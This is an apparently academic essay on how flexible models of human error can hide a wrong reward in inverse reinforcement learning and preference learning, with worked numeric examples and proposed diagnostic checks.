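The term p(T | β) is the probability of the target choices, averaged over the rewards that the model allows. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, call it the feedback. It lets a wrong reward undo the calibration, because β can move to wherever the target choices fit best. Cut inference leaves this term out:

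p_cut(β, R | C, T) = p(R | β, T) · p(β | C)

The calibration still informs the reward, but the target choices no longer influence β. Jacob and colleagues give an example from pharmacology, where researchers often trust their model of how the body processes a drug more than their model of the drug's effects. They therefore prevent the second model from distorting the first.

Suppose β on gray days is equally likely at first to be 2 or 0.5. In 20 calibration choices where the better option's reward is known to be higher by 1, the driver picks the better option 18 times, which favors β = 2 by about 52 to 1. The researcher then observes 100 trips, 62 of them by the quick route, and assumes a reward that counts only the time saved, which is worth 1. Ordinary updating on both sets of choices favors β = 0.5 by about 90 million to 1. Cut inference estimates β from the calibration choices alone, so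 the odds stay at 52 to 1 in favor of β = 2 and the time-only reward fits the trips badly, as it should.

Fixing β at its best estimate, as Ghosal and colleagues do, also stops the feedback, but it ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. The cut distribution carries that uncertainty through to the reward, but is harder to compute. In *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, Plummer (2015) showed that the cut algorithm in the widely used program OpenBUGS doesn't converge to a well-defined distribution, and suggested an improvement.

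If the reward is right, cutting the feedback discards useful information about β. Suppose the target data also include 200 night trips, on which the scenery really is worth nothing, and β is the same at night. The 20 calibration choices alone give β a standard error of about 0.69, and including the night trips would reduce it to 0.21. Even if the researcher knew the driver's gray-day choice probability exactly, an error of one standard error in β, in either direction, would put the estimated value of the scenery between 0.62 and 0.81 with the cut, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 without it.

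*Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) proves that cutting feedback from a badly wrong part of the model makes the estimate of the protected parameter more accurate, but notes that it is unclear whether to cut when the error is mild. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) proposes reducing the feedback without removing it.

Jacob and colleagues suggest choosing between the full model and the cut by how well each predicts. Here the result depends on which data are predicted. On new gray-day trips, the time-only reward has a log loss of 0.663 with β = 0.5 and 0.882 with β = 2, so the score favors the full model, whose feedback hides the missing scenery. On new calibration choices, β = 2 has the lower log loss, at 0.365 compared with 0.534 for β = 0.5. A researcher who wants to protect the rationality model should therefore use the score on calibration choices.

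### Whether calibration carries over

Calibration is useful only if people make the same kinds of errors in the target task. The seven people in Ghosal and colleagues' study answered comparisons almost optimally but struggled with demonstrations, although the rewards were the same, so a β measured on one kind of response would have been wrong for the other. The noise Zhu and colleagues estimated also varied from game to game.

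The scale of the reward has to carry over too. Ghosal and colleagues scaled every reward to a length of 1, so a β measured under one reward had the same meaning under another. Points in a game and time spent with family have no such common unit. Without one, a researcher can at best carry over a comparison, such as that people are equally consistent on gray days and at night. That comparison would still be enough to keep the driver's noise from hiding the effect of scenery on the driver's choices.

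If the assumption fails, an error in the rationality model can cause an error in the inferred reward. Suppose the researcher measures a β of 2 at a desk, but gray weather distracts the driver and lowers it to 1 on the road. If the scenery is really worth 0.5, the driver takes the quick route 62% of the time. With β fixed at 2, the researcher concludes that the scenery is worth 0.75, mistaking some of the effect of distraction for a preference for scenery.

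Calibration also requires people to adopt the reward they are told to pursue. Suppose the researcher asks the driver, whose β is 2, to count only the time saved, worth 1, in a simulator that shows the scenery. If the driver can't help enjoying the scenery, still worth 0.75, they take the quick route 62% of the time and the researcher estimates β as 0.5. With β fixed at 0.5, the researcher then infers from the real trips that the scenery is worth nothing, which is the mistake calibration was supposed to prevent.

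Varying the assigned reward can expose this problem. If the researcher raises the value of the time saved to 2, the driver takes the quick route 92% of the time, while a β of 0.5 predicts 73%. Paying people according to the assigned reward could also help them adopt it, but Ghosal and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, not by score.

They acknowledge that their method assumes a researcher can "incept" a reward into someone's head, which may be difficult in some settings. Their study couldn't test how well a calibrated β transfers to people's own values, because they also assigned the rewards they tried to infer.

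## Restricting the form of the rationality model

Researchers who can't measure people's rationality separately can still restrict which mistakes the model allows people to make. A wrong reward that could fit the behavior only with the excluded mistakes will then fit poorly, so researchers can detect it. But if people do make those mistakes, the restriction can distort the inferred reward or cast doubt on a correct one.

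### Higher probabilities for better options

Quantal response equilibrium can fit any choices in a single game if the errors are free to take any form. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded by restricting the choice probabilities directly, with four axioms:

1. Interiority: every option has some chance of being the person's choice.
2. Continuity: the probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change.
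3. Responsiveness: if one option's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
4. Monotonicity: an option with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

When the payoffs are known, these axioms rule out a lot of possible behavior. In one of their games, the first player wins by matching the second player's choice, and the second wins by not matching. A win pays 1 and a loss −1, except that one of the two matches pays the first player 9. The axioms allow only 16.7% of all possible pairs of choice probabilities.

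*Rank-dependent choice equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version that keeps only the requirement that probabilities have the same order as expected payoffs. The share of behavior it allows shrinks factorially with the number of actions. When one person chooses among options of different known values, it allows one of the 2 possible orderings of two options, one of the 6 orderings of three, and one of the 24 orderings of four.

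Monotonicity is a much weaker restriction when the reward is unknown, because some reward will always rank the options in one situation by how often the person picks them. It can rule out a reward only when the same reward must rank options in several situations, and only if the person tends to choose against that reward's ranking. The driver usually takes the slower route only on clear days, so without data from those days, the time-only reward satisfies monotonicity and the researcher doesn't notice that it omits scenery. Rewards that order the observed options correctly but get the sizes of the differences in value wrong also satisfy monotonicity.

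If monotonicity is false of people, assuming it means mistaking their usual errors for values. Steinhardt and Evans's smoker smokes at almost every opportunity, so the assumption implies that he values smoking and rules out the explanation that he is addicted and doesn't value it.

Unequal errors can also break the rule without any bias toward a particular option. Goeree and colleagues imagine three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent, normally distributed errors. The error has a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. The person almost never picks the middle option, because the best one nearly always looks better. But the worst option looks best, and is picked, about 26% of the time. Goeree and colleagues put this figure at about half, which would require a much larger variance. A researcher who assumed monotonicity would conclude that the worst option is better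 than the middle one.

They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) later recorded players' choices, asked them what they expected their opponents to do, and found systematic violations of the quantal response axioms. A model with limited strategic reasoning and risk aversion described the data well. Some of the violations may therefore reflect a wrong reward, since a risk-averse player doesn't value each extra unit of money equally.

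### The same errors in every situation

Another restriction, invariance, requires the distribution of errors to stay the same when payoffs change. The time-only reward puts the driver's quick route ahead by 1 in all weather, so under invariance it must predict the same choice probability every day. The difference between 88% at night and 62% on gray days therefore rules out this reward, whatever the shape of the error distribution and without any data from clear days.

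Invariance therefore reveals missing features whose importance varies between the observed situations, but not those whose importance is constant. For example, if the quick route always goes through an unpleasant tunnel, the same lopsided error distribution can account for the driver's dislike of the tunnel in all weather.

Haile and colleagues discuss three ways to test quantal response by comparing related games. One is to check the axioms of Goeree and colleagues, since invariance implies responsiveness. Another is to compare choices before and after a change in payoffs. The researcher subtracts the average payoff from each option's payoff, then lists the options by how much the result has risen, largest increase first. For every k, the total probability of the first k options must not fall.

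Suppose a cafeteria cuts the price of soup by 2 euros and of salad by 1 euro, and leaves the price of sandwiches unchanged. If people's errors stay the same and the reward includes everything that changed, soup cannot lose customers, and neither can soup and salad combined, although salad alone may. If people buy less soup, either their errors have changed or the reward leaves out something that changed along with the price, such as the size of the bowl.

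The remaining test involves removing options from the menu. Suppose someone chooses a sandwich over soup 70% of the time and over salad 60% of the time when offered only the two dishes being compared. If the appeal of each dish has the same distribution whatever else is on the menu, the sandwich must appeal more than both soup and salad at least 30% of the time, so the person must choose it at least that often when all three are available. All inequalities of this kind hold exactly when some stable distribution of appeal could have produced the choices.

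This test can show that errors or values depend on the menu, and the researcher doesn't need to know any payoffs to use it. But because it uses no payoffs, it can't show that the reward is wrong or support one reward over another. As long as the person sometimes picks each dish from the full menu, errors that average zero can make the choices consistent with any reward. The errors only have to make a dish's appeal extremely high on some of the occasions when the person would have picked it anyway.

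Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, let each player's utility be any increasing function of the player's own money, and let the errors have almost any distribution. They prove that if the utility functions and the error distribution stay the same across games whose payoffs vary enough, the players' choices determine both, and the model still restricts those choices in ways that can be tested.

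In their experiment, they rejected quantal response for 70% of participants under the usual assumptions, but rejected the flexible version for only 30%. The usual softmax errors also made the reward look wrong. The data then strongly rejected the assumption that players value money linearly, but with flexible errors, a linear utility fitted about as well as a curved one. In simulations where players followed the theory, a wrong assumption about either utility or errors could make a test reject the theory more than 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

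A failed test doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. Hoelzemann and colleagues mention concern for the other player and mistaken beliefs as possible reasons for the remaining failures. The first would belong in the reward and the second in the rationality model.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, tested whether probabilities move with payoffs overall. For two situations, the requirement is

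Σ (p′_j − p_j)·(u′_j − u_j) ≥ 0

where p_j and u_j are the probability and expected payoff of option j in one situation, and p′_j and u′_j are those in the other. They rejected quantal response in the pooled data from a series of games, but not for over half of the individual players. The individual tests use less data, however, so they are also less likely to detect a violation.

Considerable evidence contradicts invariance. Haile and colleagues cite an auction experiment that formally rejected a fixed error distribution, a comparison of games in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly, and several studies in which the errors changed as players gained experience. In the traveler's dilemma game, though, a single distribution did explain how behavior changed with the payoffs. Where invariance fails, a researcher who assumes it will attribute changes in noise to the reward, for example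 by mistaking distraction in gray weather for a love of scenery. For games, Haile and colleagues suggest the weaker assumption that a player's errors don't change when only the other players' payoffs do.

### One reward for several people, one planner for several environments

Assuming that people share a reward doesn't limit absorption if they all care about the same missing feature. Suppose a second driver likes the scenery as much as the first but has a β of 4 instead of 2. The time-only reward fits the first driver with a β of 2 at night and 0.5 on gray days, and the second with 4 and 1. Both drivers then appear four times less consistent on gray days than at night, which looks like good evidence that gray weather distracts drivers.

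To reveal that the reward omits scenery, the researcher must also limit how the noise can vary. In Liu and colleagues' model, noise depends on the person but not on the question. The equivalent here is to give each driver one β for all weather. The time-only reward then fails even for a single driver. Sharing a reward across people helps more when their errors differ and cancel out. But if their values actually differ, the model will treat their disagreements as noise.

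Observing the same person under different dynamics has a similar limitation, because it helps identify the reward only if the planner stays the same. Even with a fixed softmax planner, reward shaping leaves one number per state undetermined. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that a researcher can set these numbers by convention, for example by giving a reference action zero reward in every state. Behavior under different dynamics can instead provide evidence about them.

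Suppose a hiker with a β of 1 can stay at a hut, which is worth 0, or climb a ridge. The climb costs some effort, and there is a view at the top only if the clouds lift. When the chance of a view is 50%, the hiker climbs half the time, so the view must be worth twice the effort. Days with a 90% chance of a view can show how much each is worth:

| View | Effort | β on 90% days | Climbs on 50% days | Climbs on 90% days |
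| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 69% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 69% |

If the hiker climbs on 69% of the promising days, a stable β implies that the view is worth 2. If β may change with the forecast, the view could also be worth 4. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to buy the hiker a cable-car ticket that costs 3 and guarantees the view. Buying the ticket loses 1 if the view is worth 2, and not buying it misses a gain of 1 if the view is worth 4. A researcher who wrongly assumes a stable β will be confident in the wrong choice.

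### Limits on the size of errors

A researcher can let β vary within bounds instead of requiring it to be constant. If the driver's true β is 2 and the model allows values from 1 to 4, a missing feature can go undetected as long as it does no more than halve or double the recorded advantage of the quick route. Scenery worth 0.5 would therefore fit perfectly as noise, but scenery worth 0.75 would require a β of 0.5, which is outside the bounds. The resulting misfit is small enough that the researcher would need about 110 gray-day trips to favor the right reward by odds of 20 to 1. If gray weather really did lower β to 0.5, the same evidence would count against a correct time-only reward. The bounds are also meaningful only if something fixes the scale of the reward.

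Another approach is to assume that people do nearly as well as they could. The driver loses an average of 0.38 per gray-day trip under the time-only reward and 0.09 under the right reward, so a limit of 0.2 on the average loss would exclude the time-only reward. But this limit favors rewards that make the person look good, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever the person does, so the researcher must restrict the reward as well. And if people make serious mistakes, a reward that satisfies the limit has to count some of them as good choices.

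A model can also allow large errors but only a few of them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison i between two pieces of behavior its own correction δ_i:

P(option 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r₁ − r₂ + δ_i]))

Each unit of correction costs λ, so most corrections should stay at zero. If the person chose option 1, the best correction for a given reward is

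δ_i = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − (r₁ − r₂))

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the chosen option's reward is 2 lower than the alternative's. The correction is then 3.39, and the loss on that comparison, including the penalty, falls from 2.13 to 0.90. Each further unit of this gap would add only 0.2 to the loss, compared with almost 1 without corrections. Comparisons that contradict the reward therefore have less influence on it.

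Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be about as accurate as one learned from clean data if the number of corrupted comparisons is small relative to the number of reward values to estimate. If a fixed share of comparisons is corrupted, their bound on the error doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate. The theorem sets the penalty on corrections so high that every correction is zero, because each unit of correction adds 1/n to the penalty and lowers the average loss over n comparisons by less than that. The guarantee therefore describes ordinary fitting without corrections, which can also tolerate a few wrong labels.

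The better evidence for the method comes from simulated robots, whose true reward was known. In the hardest test, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels of the clearest comparisons. The table shows the trained robot's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward. The two larger percentages of flipped labels follow from their formula.

| Robot | Method | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
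| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah | With corrections | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant | Standard | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant | With corrections | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

Corrections usually helped a little, but couldn't rescue the reward when errors were common.

On human comparisons of language model outputs, the method gave nonzero corrections to 1.2% of comparisons in a dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a summarization dataset. The AI model Claude 3 Sonnet judged that the trained models beat a reference model 64.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.1% on summarization, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for standard training. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that both datasets contain noisy preferences. Claude 3 also agreed less often with the human labels on the corrected comparisons, but its disagreement doesn't show that people misreported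 their preferences.

Some of those labels could instead reflect values that the reward model failed to capture. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge something similar, that their method can treat comparisons as outliers where the true reward changes abruptly and is hard to learn. This improves the learned reward elsewhere but not in those regions.

Limits of this kind therefore expose omissions that affect many choices but miss those that affect few, even if those matter most. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a stricter variant, which drops a fixed share of the comparisons and keeps the subset that fits best. Suppose a commuter cycles every dry morning and takes the train on the one morning in a hundred that is icy. If the method may drop 1% of the data, it can drop all the icy mornings. A reward that ignores ice then fits all the remaining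 data, but anyone who acts on it will cycle on icy mornings too.

### Prior knowledge about the errors

Statisticians who fit models of physical systems have the same problem. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, presents an example from a 2014 article with Brynjarsdóttir. A machine turns effort x into work, and a simple model says that the output is θ·x, where θ is its efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual output to

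0.65·x / (1 + 0.05·x)

Fitting the simple model to 91 observations with efforts between 0.1 and 4 gives an estimated efficiency of 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. This estimate is more than six standard deviations below the true value. More data would move it toward 0.565 and shrink its standard deviation, making the wrong answer look more certain.

The usual remedy is to add a flexible discrepancy term, so that the output is θ·x + δ(x), and to assume beforehand only that δ is a smooth function centered on zero. The model then predicts well within the range of the data and gives a more realistic uncertainty about the efficiency. But the efficiency estimate still misses the true value of 0.65, because for any efficiency there is a discrepancy that reproduces the machine's output exactly. Predictions well outside the observed range also remain unreliable.

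Knowledge about friction helps estimate the machine's efficiency. O'Hagan requires the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, to have zero slope there, and to decrease as effort grows. The efficiency must then equal the slope of the output curve at zero effort, which is 0.65, so observations near that point are informative. If the machine lost a tenth of its output even at the smallest efforts, the same constraints would lead to an estimate of 0.585.

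The equivalent for people is knowing where their errors are small, or how much they are likely to vary. Suppose a researcher believes that β on gray days is probably within a factor of about 1.65 of β at night, meaning that the logarithm of their ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5. The time-only reward fits only if the ratio is 1 to 4. Under this prior, that ratio is about 47 times less plausible than equal values, which favors the explanation that includes scenery. If the standard deviation is 1 instead, the factor is only 2.6. Further trips at night and on gray days won't change either factor, since both explanations predict those trips perfectly. Unlike a general preference for simplicity, this prior is a specific assumption about drivers, and it will mislead if gray weather is more distracting than the researcher thinks.

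### Measuring how much a model rules out

It is often hard to see how restrictive a model is. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this by fitting the model to randomly generated patterns of behavior that satisfy some basic condition, such as preferring more money to less. For each pattern, they divide the error of the model's best fit by the error of a naive rule. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. A value of 0 means the model fits every pattern perfectly, and 1 means it never improves on the naive rule.

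A version of prospect theory with only three parameters predicted people's valuations of 50 lotteries almost as well as possible, but it also fitted made-up valuations well. A model of how many steps ahead players reason in games fitted most made-up behavior badly. A simpler model of the same games, in which players give softmax responses to an opponent who chooses at random, predicted real players better and fitted made-up behavior even worse. The two models of games have the same number of parameters, so counting parameters would not have shown that the simpler one is more restrictive.

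The same calculation can show how much behavior a rationality model could make a wrong reward fit. Suppose made-up drivers take the quick route with a probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently at night, on gray days and on clear days. The naive rule predicts even odds, and the error is the squared difference in probability. For the time-only reward, the results are:

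| Rationality model | Restrictiveness | Error removed, average made-up driver | Error removed, actual driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One β of at least 0 | 0.83 | 17% | 12% |
| β(s) of at least 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| β(s) of either sign | 0 | 100% | 100% |

With one β, the time-only reward fits the actual driver worse than it fits a typical made-up driver, which is a strong sign that something is wrong. With a separate β for each situation, the model removes 75% of the error for the actual driver, but it also removes half of the error for drivers who behave at random, so the 75% is weaker evidence for the reward than it seems. If β can be negative, a perfect fit is no evidence that the reward is right.

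Cross-validation doesn't provide this information, and it tends to favor more flexible models as data accumulate. But Fudenberg and colleagues say that intuition and prior knowledge must guide the choice of made-up behavior used to measure restrictiveness. A model can also be restrictive in ways unrelated to the feature missing from the reward.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) extends the measure to theories that come with a prior over their parameters. For three theories of choice between lotteries, the formulas excluded little conceivable behavior, while priors based on published estimates excluded most of what the formulas allowed. Predictions drawn from these priors kept 66% of the predictive success of fitted prospect theory and 85% of that of fitted expected utility, but only 3% of that of a fitted theory based on disappointment. A prior can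 therefore rule out a great deal and still be nearly useless for prediction. The priors also worked less well for losses than for gains, so knowledge of people's errors in one kind of choice may not carry over to another.

### Whether the limits are value judgments

All these limits concern the errors, but as with a low β, the formulas don't distinguish a mistake from a reason the researcher left out. Goeree and colleagues let the same error term represent misperception in one setting and envy or altruism in another. A limit on errors therefore also limits what can count as a mistake. Under monotonicity, for example, whatever a person usually does when fully aware of the options can't be a mistake.

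This is why Armstrong and Mindermann called for normative assumptions. For example, participants in Hoelzemann and colleagues' experiment tended to choose the action at the top of the screen more often than its payoff warranted, which the researchers call a systematic error. A reward with a bonus for the top position would predict the same choices. Hardly anyone would defend that reward, but that is because of what we believe people could sensibly value.

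Whether risk aversion is a preference or a mistake is more contentious. In an earlier matching-pennies experiment that Haile and colleagues discuss, a model with independent, identically distributed errors did not fit the data when utility was assumed to equal money, but adding risk aversion to the utility function restored the fit. Economists usually treat risk aversion as a preference. Someone who thinks it is foolish to be cautious over a few dollars could accept all of the experiment's results, still call the caution a mistake, and advise the players differently.

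One reply is that whether someone made a mistake is a factual question about how they reached the choice. Forgetting and misreading can leave evidence other than the choice, and a researcher can tell participants about the top-of-screen effect and see whether they choose differently. This is a good way to settle many cases. It still assumes that an informed choice reveals a person's values better than an uninformed one, but far more people would accept that assumption than any particular list of biases.

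Invariance is also easier to defend as a factual claim than monotonicity. Experimenters who set the payoffs can test invariance, and several have rejected it. When the payoffs are unknown, however, a researcher can explain away almost any violation of invariance by assuming a different reward.

Goeree and colleagues defend monotonicity differently, as part of what noisy rationality means. They say that a model without it would describe a weak form of "anti-rationality". This argument is persuasive for low-stakes, frequent and well-understood choices, such as a commuter's route, where we would hardly call something a preference if the person usually chose against it. It is much less persuasive for the smoker, because the dispute is over whether the smoker's regular behavior reflects what they prefer.

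A more practical reply is that we need to classify the driver's occasional detours as errors or preferences only when the answer changes what someone should do. At night and on gray days, the quick route is best either way. On clear days, a navigation system that treats the detours as mistakes will send the driver on the wrong route.

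## Checks that expose a wrong reward behind a good fit

An analyst who doesn't know the true reward can't measure how wrong the inferred one is, but can look for signs that the rationality model is compensating for an error in the reward. Three of the five checks below (refitting, searching the noise and planting errors) need only existing data and a computer. The other two, testing the reward with an independent planner and changing the choices, need people's judgments or new behavior.

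### Refit the reward with several rationality models

The analyst starts with a restrictive rationality model, loosens it step by step, and refits the reward each time. Fudenberg and colleagues' restrictiveness measure is a better guide to the order than the number of parameters. For each fit, the analyst records the held-out likelihood and which option scores highest under the reward in each of a fixed list of decisions, including some rare and high-stakes ones.

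Recommendations that change as the likelihood rises are the warning sign. In Hess and Rose's models of Danish travelers, the estimated value of an hour saved went from 38 to 9 to 26 kroner as the fit improved. For a traveler who can save an hour for 20 kroner, the recommendation goes from paying to refusing and back to paying. These reversals don't show which answer is right, but an analyst who reported only one fit would hide how much the answer depends on the rationality model.

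When the list of decisions would be very long, measuring the distance between rewards can supplement it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) suggests comparing a refitted reward with an earlier version that people trust, without training and testing a policy. A small distance suggests that the two rewards agree in typical situations, but they may still rank decisions in opposite orders in a rare one.

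Recommendations normally shift somewhat when data are scarce. Bajgar and colleagues found that the effect of a wrong β on the learned action probabilities also depended on the number of demonstrations. Refitting each model to random resamples of the data shows how much the recommendations would change from sampling variation alone.

A stable ranking can also be misleading. The driver's time-only reward ranks the quick route first under every rationality model because it includes no other feature.

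### Look for missing features in the noise

After fitting the model, the analyst lists the estimated noise or bias for each situation, or how improbable each action was under the model. The analyst then tests whether features left out of the reward predict these numbers in held-out data. If an office worker seems careless mainly when the floor is wet, the analyst adds the wet floor to the reward and refits. If the estimated noise then becomes about the same on wet and dry days, the noise term was probably absorbing an error in the reward.

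Before searching for features, it helps to know whether the recorded ones could predict more. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing. If there are many recorded choices for each situation, the observed frequencies give the lowest achievable error. Otherwise, a flexible machine learning model can be used to approximate it. Zhu and colleagues scored their models of games on a similar scale.

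Low completeness means the recorded features contain information the model doesn't use, so the analyst should change the form of the reward or the planner. For example, Kim and colleagues' model of pedestrians with varying foresight had a completeness of under 5%, if we use pure imitation to estimate the best achievable prediction. High completeness means better predictions would require new variables. It doesn't show that the reward is right, since flexible noise can raise a model with a wrong reward to 100% completeness.

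A feature that predicts noise may also be a genuine cause of mistakes, as when long phone contracts confuse people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the same problem a precise form by letting each feature i have its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β_i·θ_i·φ_i)

where θ_i is the weight of the feature in the reward and φ_i its total along the path. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop (θ_i near 0), or they may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright (β_i near 0). The demonstrations are the same in both cases.

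Merker and colleagues therefore use the variation only to decide what to ask about. They compare how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations that optimize it and in simulations that don't. The robot then names the features that people seem to have neglected and asks for demonstrations that take them into account. This works only for features on the robot's list, so it can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to include.

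### How much could hidden information explain?

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses information that the person had but the researcher didn't record. Suppose doctors give Treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, standard IRL may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time, even if they made the right choice for every patient.

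Their method first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data and freezes it. It then gives each episode, such as one patient's stay in intensive care, its own adjustment to the reward:

r(x,a) = base reward(x,a) + Σ κ(x, μ_k)·z_k,a

Here x is the recorded state and a is the action. Each κ is a bump centered on a point μ_k among the recorded states, and z_k,a is how much the adjustment favors action a near that point. A penalty keeps the adjustments small. Their average size estimates how much hidden information would be needed to make the behavior look nearly optimal.

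Benac and colleagues tested this by hiding information. In a simulated navigation task where one hidden yes-or-no fact determined the right path, the average adjustment was 1.2. It was 1.1 when one fact governed two decisions, and 2.7 when each decision depended on a separate fact. In a cancer simulator, the average rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's state. The adjustments were also largest when the ordinary reward predicted treatment badly, which could help an analyst work out what is missing.

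They then studied treatment for low blood pressure in 1,684 real intensive care admissions, with about 100,000 recorded steps:

| Features recorded | Accuracy, base reward | Accuracy, adjusted reward | Average size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All available features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

With all the features included, the adjustments account for about 71% of the clinicians' apparent departures from the base reward. The method assumes that clinicians are nearly optimal, so it attributes departures to missing information even when they come from carelessness or real disagreement. Hidden information may therefore have caused less than 71% of them.

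The adjusted accuracy is weak evidence because the method fits each stay's adjustments to the same actions it then predicts. Each stay's adjustments have 120 coefficients, although the penalty shrinks most of them, and a stay has only about 59 steps on average. Accuracy is about 90% even when time is the only recorded feature, so the size of the adjustments is much more informative. The adjustments shrink by 59% when all the features are available, as they should if the features contain information that clinicians use.

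The size also depends on the temperature, which Benac and colleagues hold fixed, so the 5.63 can't be interpreted on its own. For comparison, an analyst could simulate clinicians who see only the recorded features and make random mistakes. If the simulation produced adjustments of a similar size, the real data would give no reason to suspect missing information.

Freezing the reward stops the adjustments from changing it, but a missing feature may already have distorted it in the first stage. The method is therefore better at showing where a reward is incomplete than at correcting it.

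### Plant an error

Simulations can show how likely a check is to detect a missing feature. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend a related test called parameter recovery. Researchers simulate people with known parameters, fit the same model to the simulated choices, and see whether the estimates match. Wilson and Collins warn that even successful recovery is a best case, because real people are more complicated than the model.

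A planted error makes the test harder:

1. Simulate people with a known reward and realistic noise.
2. Remove one feature from the reward, and fit the rest under each rationality model.
3. Test whether each fit is visibly bad, and measure its regret under the known reward.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the fit looks good while the regret is high.

Suppose a simulated customer has a β of 0.2 per euro and dislikes the terms of long phone contracts, but the fitted reward counts only the money saved. The customer decides whether to take long contracts that save 5, 10 or 20 euros, with equal numbers of each. The table shows how often a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would notice the bad fit, according to a large-sample approximation:

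| Cost of the terms to the customer | β for long contracts | 60 choices | 150 choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 euros | Held at 0.2 | 98% | Over 99% |
| 7.5 euros | Fitted | 57% | 94% |
| 75% of the saving | Held at 0.2 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 75% of the saving | Fitted | 5% | 5% |

With a fitted β, the test misses a fixed cost in 43% of the smaller datasets. When the cost is proportional to the saving, the test flags 5% of datasets, but these are all false alarms.

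In a similar test, Wilson and Collins gave simulated learners a preference for one side of the screen. This preference enters the choice formula exactly like an extra reward for that side. Leaving it out of the fitted model distorted the estimates of β and the learning rate, although neither parameter has anything to do with sides. Including it greatly improved both estimates.

They also recommend model recovery, which involves simulating data from each candidate model, fitting all the candidates to each dataset, and counting how often the model that generated the data is selected. Among five models of a slot-machine task with noisy choices, the most complex was selected for only 30% of the datasets it generated. When it was selected, it had generated the data 97% of the time, assuming all five models were equally likely beforehand. A model of random responding was always selected for its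 own data, but it had generated only 54% of the datasets for which it was selected. A study of absorption should include both a complete reward with simple noise and an incomplete reward with flexible noise among the candidates.

A better-fitting model can fail obviously when researchers run it on its own. Wilson and Collins describe an example that Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin published in 2017. A simulated learner did a task in which the better option sometimes changed. A model that merely repeated recent choices predicted the learner's choices better than one that responded to wins and losses. But the repeating model couldn't switch when the better option changed, because it ignored rewards. This test is useful, though a wrong reward can pass it if the rationality model paired with it compensates well enough.

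The choice of score also matters. Virk and colleagues left out one of five features while also fitting the temperature, and found that the error in predicted behavior was small and fell with more data. They measured the reward's error against the best approximation that the other four features allowed, so the test shows that the method finds this approximation, but not how far the approximation is from the true reward.

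The small behavioral error is also less impressive than it seems, because the simulated players chose their actions almost at random. A rough calculation from the experiment's settings suggests that assigning all ten actions equal probability would misplace only about 6% of the probability.

Planted-error tests also need controls. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) compares fixing three reward weights at wrong values with fixing three others at their true values. The second case controls for the effect of having fewer weights to adjust. Separate conditions leave out interactions between features and add irrelevant ones.

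Wilson and Collins advise simulating people with parameters similar to those estimated from real data. But if absorption has lowered the estimated β, the simulated people will be too noisy, and the omission will seem harder to detect than it is. Using a β from calibration tasks avoids this problem.

### Give the reward to an independent planner

The analyst can also give the inferred reward to a planner that played no part in fitting it, and ask people whether they would want the resulting behavior. This can be revealing because, under certain assumptions, optimizing a reward that lacks relevant features can lead to arbitrarily bad results under the true reward (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell 2020, cited by Skalse and Abate). If the commuter's inferred reward leaves out ice, for example, the planner would cycle on icy mornings. Judges would notice only if they saw an icy morning, so the analyst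 should show them situations where the planner and the person behave most differently.

The planner must be independent because a reward may work well only with the policy or planner that developed alongside it. Shah and colleagues' best predictor had such a reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that some learned rewards fail when used to train a new policy from scratch, and that testing only the original policy can miss this failure. They recommend making such retraining a routine part of evaluation.

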